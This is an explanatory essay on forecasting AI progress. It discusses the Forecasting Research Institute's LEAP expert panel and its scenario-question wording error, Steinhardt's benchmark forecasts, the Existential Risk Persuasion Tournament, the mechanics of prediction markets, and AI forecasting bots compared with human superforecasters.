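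When each round of a survey asks different experts, the average answer may change because experts have changed their minds or because experts with different views replied. Asking the same panel each time can distinguish between these explanations.

### Who is on the panel

The team wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It drew up lists of authors of highly cited or top-rated AI papers, prominent economists, people who had worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and people other invitees recommended.

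Of the 4,013 people on the four main lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 3.5% for industry staff and 11% for policy researchers. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, and it includes many people who worry about AI. About 8% of participants worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of invitees.

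Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers so that a lab employee's forecast counted about twice as much. The typical expert forecast did not change, and none moved by more than 0.38 standard deviations. This is reassuring, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. If the few lab employees who agreed to fill in a long survey every month think differently from their colleagues, giving their answers more weight makes the problem worse.

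Experts receive $2,000 a year for twelve surveys, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel. Keeping experts on the panel will be difficult even though they are paid. The number finishing a survey fell by 23% after the first wave and by another 4% after the second. If 4% left every month, only about a quarter would remain after three years.

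### How the questions work

Staff take topics from research papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, company leaders' public statements, an academic advisory board and the panelists. In one wave, for example, panelists listed AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. According to a staff reply under the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the team then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave.

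Each wave has five or six questions. They cover what goes into AI (such as investment and electricity), what AI can do, how widely people use it, what effects it has, and broad scenarios that combine these. Panelists see the resolution criteria and any past data before they answer. Even so, the team threw out a question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misread it.

For most quantities, each panelist gives three numbers: the median, which the result is equally likely to be above or below, and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which mark a range that should contain the result half the time. The range shows how sure the panelist was, which a single best guess would not. The ranges will also help check for overconfidence. If far fewer than half of the results fall inside them, they were too narrow.

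The institute usually reports the median of the panelists' medians. One extreme answer hardly affects this number, whereas a single superforecaster's answer dominated some of the averages in the conditional-tree study.

### What the first three waves found

The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 9% or less, and a quarter gave one of 30% or more. The survey listed the current figure as 2%, but a later version of the study that figure came from estimated between 1.6% and 6.6% for November 2024. Murphy and colleagues use the midpoint, 4.1%, and describe the forecast as a more than fourfold increase. For panelists who accepted the 2%, a forecast of 18% meant a ninefold increase, and they might have given a higher forecast if they had seen 4.1% instead.

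Experts expected more progress than the public in 71% of 68 comparable forecasts. They mostly agreed with superforecasters, with some large exceptions. The median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8% and the median member of the public 12%. Superforecasters predicted that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

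### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide spread of forecasts can arise in two ways. Experts may each be unsure, or they may each be fairly sure of different things. To separate these, Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each expert's three numbers, pooled the curves, and divided the variance (a measure of spread) into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

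Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two means each lie 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance.

The team found something very close to this. Across all the questions where panelists gave ranges, uncertainty within experts' forecasts accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. If the experts had all agreed on the same central forecast without becoming more certain of it, about half of the variance would have remained. Reducing that half would take new evidence about AI, not just persuasion among the experts.

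The calculation requires everyone to forecast the same quantity for the same date and to give a range. It doesn't work for dates given for different targets, such as AGI and full automation, or for the price in a prediction market, which can be the same whether traders are all unsure or split into two confident camps.

The 51% probably overstates real disagreement, since some experts will have interpreted the same words differently or typed a number without much thought. The split also depends on the curves fitted to each expert's answers, because three numbers give little information about how likely the expert thinks extreme outcomes are. The share due to disagreement also varies by question. It was 59% of the variance in forecasts of AI-discovered drug sales in 2030, but 47% for work hours in the same year. Among the public, it was 63% overall.

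The experts' professions explained little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on every forecast with a clear link to AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance. Most groups had only about 70 people, so these tests could have missed moderate differences. But Karger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about economic forecasts, so the stereotype of sceptical economists and excitable AI engineers seems at least exaggerated.

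### The wording error

One question in the first wave was about overall AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

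The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could easily have a 90% chance of winning.

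The two numbers are related as follows:

expected share choosing "rapid" = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share who would choose "rapid" if it didn't. In an example much like one from the blogger titotal, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

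The equation also shows that readers can't infer an expert's probability of rapid progress from the published figure alone. An expert who answered 23% and had the same view of the panel would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance. If the expert instead expected 70% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and 5% to choose it wrongly, the same answer would imply a 28% chance. The share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the whole panel would answer correctly.

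Few people would probably work this out during a survey. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalises the squared error, so the best answer in titotal's example is 36%. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

titotal therefore argued that panelists had probably answered different questions. The scenario descriptions ran to about three and a half pages with no reminder at the end of what the survey was asking, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question. The report's authors had also confused the versions. In the main text they presented the answers as chances of rapid progress, while in a footnote they described them as chances that the panel would choose "rapid". Rewording the report could correct the description of the question, but nobody can now tell which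 question each person answered.

By early December 2025 the institute had reworded the report and the launch post, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, still defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute could not score answers to a direct question or reward accuracy. A later vote by the panel would at least produce a result. Ezra Karger, another author, added that the report's five main findings each had several pieces of evidence behind them and that the error had no large effect on them.

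titotal agreed that the rest of the report could stand, and this seems right. Most of the questions are about measurable things like electricity use. But the error matters more for the finding that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, because this was the most direct evidence about general capabilities. titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then adding questions that can be scored, such as the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. This would make the survey longer, but the institute would know what its experts believed.

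Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. The slow one already included household robots that load dishwashers, and there was no option for stalled progress, so the choices could have pushed people towards higher forecasts. Murphy replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, which would be "slow" even if AI fell short of that scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. Bouchard was right that only a second version of the question could show how much the choices influenced people. The robots may prove too ambitious for 2030, but the programming part of the slow scenario looks much less demanding after METR's results in 2026.

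### How the forecasts compare with events

Several of the panel's forecasts for 2030 already look too low.

| Target | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after December 2025 |
| Longest software task done with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
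| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast covered the benchmark's first three tiers, where the best score was 19% at the time of the survey. A fourth tier contains much harder problems. The 94% that Todd reported exceeds the forecast whichever tiers it covers. According to the reference wiki systems-analysis.ru, the version that Epoch AI released in June 2026 has 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in the fourth. A system that scored 94% across all four tiers would have solved about 318 of the 338 problems. Even if it solved all 43 in the fourth tier, it would have solved about 275 of the other 295, or 93%. If the 94% covers only the fourth tier, the score on the easier tiers was presumably at least as high.

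The June 2026 version is a revision, so the problems may not be exactly the ones the panelists had in mind. This could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for a rise from 19% to 94%. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030. Forecasters had done much better over a shorter period in a different survey, which Epoch AI scored. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

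GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro set, but with so few problems the result is less impressive than it looks. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Still, the institute has confirmed that the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2030 cannot be too high.

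The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize, and only one of the others had been solved when the panel gave its forecasts. A single surprise helps distinguish between the experts, though it cannot show that they were badly calibrated, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A quarter of the experts had put the chance of success by 2027 at 3% or less, while a tenth had put it at about 45% or more. The result is about fifteen times as likely if the chance was 45% as if it was 3%.

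The AI result may not count officially for some time, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many of the more sceptical panelists thought this rule made success by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. If the institute waits for the prize, the 2027 question will resolve "no", and the sceptics will score well on it even though they were wrong about what AI could do by then.

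Readers can also use the panelists' written reasons to check whether correct forecasts rested on sound reasoning. Many optimists relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a problem, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Another optimist named the Riemann hypothesis as especially suitable for AI. A more skeptical panelist, a mathematician, wrote that the current approach did not seem to extend to deep creativity at all.

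These early results may make the panel look more pessimistic than it is. A forecast of the best score by 2030 can prove too low as soon as a system beats it, but it can't prove too high until 2030 is over. All four targets also concern AI's abilities in mathematics or programming. Any evidence that the experts were too optimistic about self-driving cars or the use of AI at work would mostly arrive later.

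Researchers can also check one panel's forecasts against each other before any outcomes are known. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but eight-hour tasks only by 2030. Task length would then slightly more than double in up to four years. Murphy and colleagues had earlier thought that METR's time horizons were probably growing by a factor of between four and ten each year. At a factor of four, the increase from 3.4 hours to eight would take about seven months. Experts may have expected a sharp slowdown or doubted that METR could still measure such long tasks, but many may also have answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

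### How the panel changed its forecasts

The institute first repeated a question in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It again asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is the rise of humans.

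The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from people who took part in both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Mean level in 2025 | Mean level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small, given that AI did better than the panel expected on several tests during those nine months. But there was a lot of individual movement in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Some of them presumably had good reasons, but others may not have remembered their first answer. With new respondents, it would have been hard to detect such a small average change among so much variation.

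Superforecasters moved to the experts' original position and slightly past it. They had initially expected less progress than the experts, and both groups had underestimated AI in the institute's 2022 tournament, so new evidence may have persuaded them. But the institute had also published the first results in November 2025, so panelists could see how others had answered. Dalkey found that people using the Delphi technique moved more strongly towards the group's answer than towards the truth. The pull of the group's answer cannot be the whole explanation, since the experts also moved up, away from the superforecasters.

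Wave 8 also included a new question about AGI, which the institute defined as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median answer was 80%. The panel is still the judge in this question, but panelists give a probability, which avoids the worst ambiguity of the scenario question.

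The institute summarised the experts' timeline as a median of 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% in roughly 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about Wave 5, that the institute's blog post left out nuances in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it supplies the superforecasters and sells their forecasts, but readers still need to check the conditions attached to the headline numbers.

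The next two waves asked new questions, so they don't show whether the experts changed their minds again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

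Most questions in these waves were conditional on the speed of AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a forecast US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress.

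To combine such forecasts into one overall risk, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is, and the badly worded question failed to establish this. With the moderate scenario left out for simplicity, a 4% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 2.3%, and a 28% chance gives 4.2%. Both chances are compatible with the 23% the panel gave in the first wave.

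## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets reward people mainly for being right, whereas LEAP pays experts mainly for taking part. Tournaments and markets have produced many of the AI forecasts that people have been able to check. The 2020 panel rated both below average for importance. Tournaments have since been good at showing who was wrong about AI and by how much, but most of their forecasters underestimated progress. There is less evidence on markets, partly because few of their questions are about AI.

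### How a tournament scores and combines forecasts

Tournament organisers publish questions with resolution criteria and closing dates. Forecasters enter probabilities and can usually revise them until a question closes. Once the outcome is known, the organisers score the forecasts and pay out prizes.

Plain Brier scores are a poor way to compare people who answered different questions, since anyone can get an excellent score by sticking to easy ones. Metaculus therefore scores forecasters relative to others who answered the same question. To compare two forecasters, A and B, on a yes-or-no question, it uses the probabilities they gave to whatever happened:

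head-to-head score for A = 100 × ln(A's probability ÷ B's probability)

If A said 60%, B said 50% and the event happened, A scores about +18. If it didn't happen, A scores about −22, because A gave that outcome 40% and B gave it 50%. Unlike the Brier score, this score has no limit on how much a forecaster can lose on one question. Someone who gave 0.1% to an event that happened, when a rival gave it 10%, scores −461, which could cancel a season of small gains.

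Awarding a prize only for first place can encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs, even when the scoring rule rewards honesty. Suppose 100 people all think an event has a 60% chance, and only the best forecast wins. If they all report 60%, each can expect a hundredth of the prize. If one of them reports 61% instead, that person has, by their own estimate, a 60% chance of winning the whole prize. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on world events, reduces this incentive by sharing its $5,000 among the human entrants in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

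Organisers also combine the entries into one forecast, usually the median. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, because older ones may have missed the news. The benefit of combining is easiest to see with a plain average:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

If three people forecast an event at 50%, 70% and 90% and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117 (lower is better). Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and its advantage grows as the forecasters disagree more. Averaging helps little when they all make the same mistake, as forecasters often have about AI.

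### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four machine-learning benchmarks: MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems that his group had created; MMLU, a knowledge test; a test of recognising deliberately altered images; and a test of understanding video. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, gave a probability distribution for the best score on each benchmark as of June 30 in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

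Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters predicted a best MATH score of 12.7% for June 2022, up from 6.9% when they made the forecast. The result was 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly optimistic. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%, which was also far out in the tail of their distribution. Progress on video was somewhat faster than they expected, but progress on altered images was somewhat slower.

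Some of the error may have come from the platform, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

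The size of the miss on MATH was also partly luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model whose results appeared on the day the question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the best result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Because the result of a single question can depend this much on timing, the misses on MMLU and in Samotsvety's forecast are better evidence of a general mistake than the size of the miss on MATH.

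Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for 2023. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus users had made very similar forecasts on the same day, and Steinhardt judged theirs slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) also compared these groups with the AI experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. That tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the actual results. It implied a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. If either group's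 range had been about right, its figures should have been near 5%.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. This ranking is the experiment's best evidence of who was best calibrated, but two benchmarks are far too few to establish calibration. Steinhardt was also ranking his own forecasts, and using Metaculus's later forecast as the truth was bound to favour Metaculus. The evidence that the Hypermind forecasters did poorly is stronger, because actual results fell far outside their range two years in a row.

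The year before, Steinhardt had thought machine-learning researchers were even further off than the forecasters. He based this on casual conversations, whereas the experts in the tournament had written down numbers and had some money at stake. He now thinks experts can forecast well with a little training and the right incentives, though experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better at it than most.

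The MATH question shows how much resolution criteria matter. The paper behind the 69.6% included a method that added about ten points, but that method used training data the rules did not allow. Soon after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One reader thought this should count, since nothing in Metaculus's version of the question seemed to exclude it. Another replied that the rules had banned calculators from the start, because a program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. So two platforms could ask for "the best score on MATH" and get results about fifteen points apart.

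### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament in Steinhardt's comparison was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute gave 80 experts and 89 superforecasters a set of 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and human extinction. Participants worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. They could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' answers, a possible way to reward forecasts that won't resolve for decades.

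Few participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk changed their minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert finished with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster with 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The format may partly explain why so few people were persuaded. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and then waiting, probably more than a week, for comments from teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames. According to a reader of the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

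By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
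| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended largely on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. On that view, the results are modest evidence that the experts understood AI better.

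The results on climate technology are another reason for caution. The superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore have come from experts' general optimism about technology in their own field.

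Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

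The tournament also tested whether short-term accuracy could show whose long-term forecasts to trust, as Sarma and colleagues hope. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Short-term records could still be useful. If most participants were about equally skilled, 38 questions would not reliably separate them, and few of those questions were about AI. But these records do not yet help anyone choose between 1% and 6% estimates of extinction risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

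### How a market price comes to stand for a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to make 10 cents on each contract by buying, and one who thinks it is 50% likely expects to make 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, and observers read a final price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

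The price in a prediction market is a kind of average of traders' estimates that gives more weight to people who bet more. This is useful if those people know more, and over time accurate traders should end up with more money to bet. But the price also reflects fees, and in a market with few traders it may reflect one person's opinion. Some people also trade as insurance. A company that would lose business if a law passed might knowingly overpay for a contract that pays out if it passes.

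For long-term AI questions, the most serious problem is that money tied up in a contract can't earn interest elsewhere. The value of the contract today is:

value = probability × $1 ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an event with a 60% chance of happening occurs. At 5% interest, the contract is worth 0.60 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about $0.37 today. Someone who read that price as a probability would conclude that the event was unlikely. At 10% interest, the contract would be worth about $0.23, even though nobody had changed their estimate of the event's probability.

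Correcting the price for interest isn't always enough, because there may be hardly any trading. On many exchanges, the "yes" buyer and the "no" buyer together put up the $1 that one of them will receive. If the contract lasts ten years and the exchange pays no interest, that $1 payout is worth only 61 cents today at a 5% interest rate. Both buyers can then expect to beat a 5% savings account only if their probabilities differ by at least 63 percentage points. For a one-year contract, a gap of five points is enough.

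Exchanges can reduce the discounting problem by paying interest on traders' stakes. Traders can also sell before the end, but then they are partly betting on what other traders will think. Neither solution helps with a contract on human extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings. Metaculus avoids the discounting problem because its users don't stake money, but they still don't get a score on a long-term question until it resolves.

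### How accurate real-money markets are

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of crowd forecasts for about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Across all subjects combined, events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

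Good average accuracy over a million questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on the small share about AI, and there is little published evidence on those. Results may not carry over from one exchange to another. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compared calibration on two large real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. In Kalshi's political markets, the relationship between prices and outcomes differed between large and small trades. On Polymarket, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for correlation between trades in the same market.

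Some traders' profits suggest that market prices have been less accurate than they could be. One founder of Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, turned $35 into about $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a gain that large, although winners are more likely to be heard about than losers. The founder did not expect to repeat it. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the founder's AI had already taken most of the easy profits and that similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. If so, prices should become more accurate, but mainly on questions with enough money at stake to attract such systems.

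Inside knowledge is a particular concern for AI questions, because a company's staff may know a model's test scores months before anyone else. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT skipped the MMLU questions because they already knew GPT-4's score. When they mentioned this in the comments on Steinhardt's second post, one reader replied that prediction markets should encourage insiders, since their trades make prices more accurate. Another answered that such trading wrongs the company that trusted the insiders with the secret.

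Both have a point, but a market also needs ordinary traders. If they expect to lose to insiders, they may stop trading, and then the price will be a poor forecast whenever no insider is active. Staff may also be able to change the outcome. Steinhardt heard that the timing of the Minerva paper was a coincidence, but in a large real-money market, anyone who could delay such a paper by a day could have decided who got paid. Outsiders can't easily measure how often people trade on AI companies' secrets.

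### How platforms choose questions

Commercial exchanges need questions that people want to bet on. *ForecastGym* (2026) drew on 5,099 candidate questions from Polymarket and 1,655 from Kalshi to build a test for AI forecasters. Sport made up 95.5% of the Polymarket questions and 92.2% of the Kalshi questions, leaving roughly 230 and 130 on other subjects. These counts somewhat exaggerate the dominance of sport, since a single match can produce many questions. But even with quotas to widen the range of subjects, 109 of the final 150 questions were about sport or culture.

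Platforms also favour questions that are easy to resolve, because when money is at stake, people will exploit any difference between the written criteria and the ordinary meaning of the question. Conditional questions are less attractive to platforms because they draw fewer customers and the exchange must refund everyone if the condition isn't met. Yet Sarma and colleagues think conditional questions would help governments most.

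Sponsors can pay for questions that would not attract enough interest on their own. Steinhardt did this when he chose four benchmarks and funded the prizes. The questions then reflect the sponsor's interests instead of the users', which is an improvement only if the sponsor has thought about what is worth knowing. The same applies to customers of the new AI forecasting companies. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the quickest buyers so far have been hedge funds, which will mostly want forecasts they can trade on.

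A platform can also draw its questions from a prepared list. Metaculus based its "Future of AI" series on a list of key AI questions from Arb Research, a research consultancy. Four people drew up the list, and Will Aldred, a Metaculus analyst, developed part of it into questions for the site. These questions covered subjects including leading AI models, safety teams at AI companies and the EU's AI Act. This division of labour seems sensible, because Arb's researchers could concentrate on identifying important questions, while Metaculus had staff who could write resolution criteria and users who could forecast.

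Only part of the list became Metaculus questions, and a concern like the influence of safety teams has to be turned into something countable, such as team size, before anyone can score a forecast about it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the series was more informative than user-proposed questions would have been. Interview-derived questions performed better in the conditional-tree study, which suggests that the series could have been more informative, but that study chose its questions by a different method.

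### AI systems as forecasters

Finding people to answer a long list of questions has always been expensive, but AI may change that. A typical AI forecaster is a language model inside a program that guides it through the research. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

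Metaculus has compared forecasting bots with professional forecasters since 2024. It chooses ten people with excellent records on its site and combines their forecasts. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on questions not used in the comparison. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head scores, the latest of which comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

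| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 59.8%. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Expanding the bot team to all 274 bots did not help. That team scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots' forecasts outweighed those of the best.

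On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone, in less than 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat startups that had raised over $15 million between them. However, the humans who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a contest of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck.

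In February, when Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, its current testing programme, it projected that AI models would overtake its user community by about April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. These projections are not directly comparable with the results above because they were for ordinary models with a standard prompt, while the contests also include systems built specially for forecasting.

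### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions are generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from forecasting platforms and markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind at around 0.15. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which require more judgement and less data processing.

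Good Judgment, the company that supplies the superforecasters, disputes this, partly because of the human baseline. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The company's *Not So Fast* argues that a new human round, which the institute had planned for the autumn, would fix this only temporarily. That is true if the institute waits another two years before repeating it. Regular human rounds on the same questions as the AI systems, which Metaculus has, would largely solve the problem.

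Another objection is that the institute keeps testing new systems, so one of them is likely to beat the superforecasters by luck. If ten slightly weaker systems each had an independent 10% chance of coming out ahead, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. Early rankings have been unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still was in April. But luck is a less convincing explanation now that several different systems have come close, and Metaculus's bot team did not have the advantage of many attempts.

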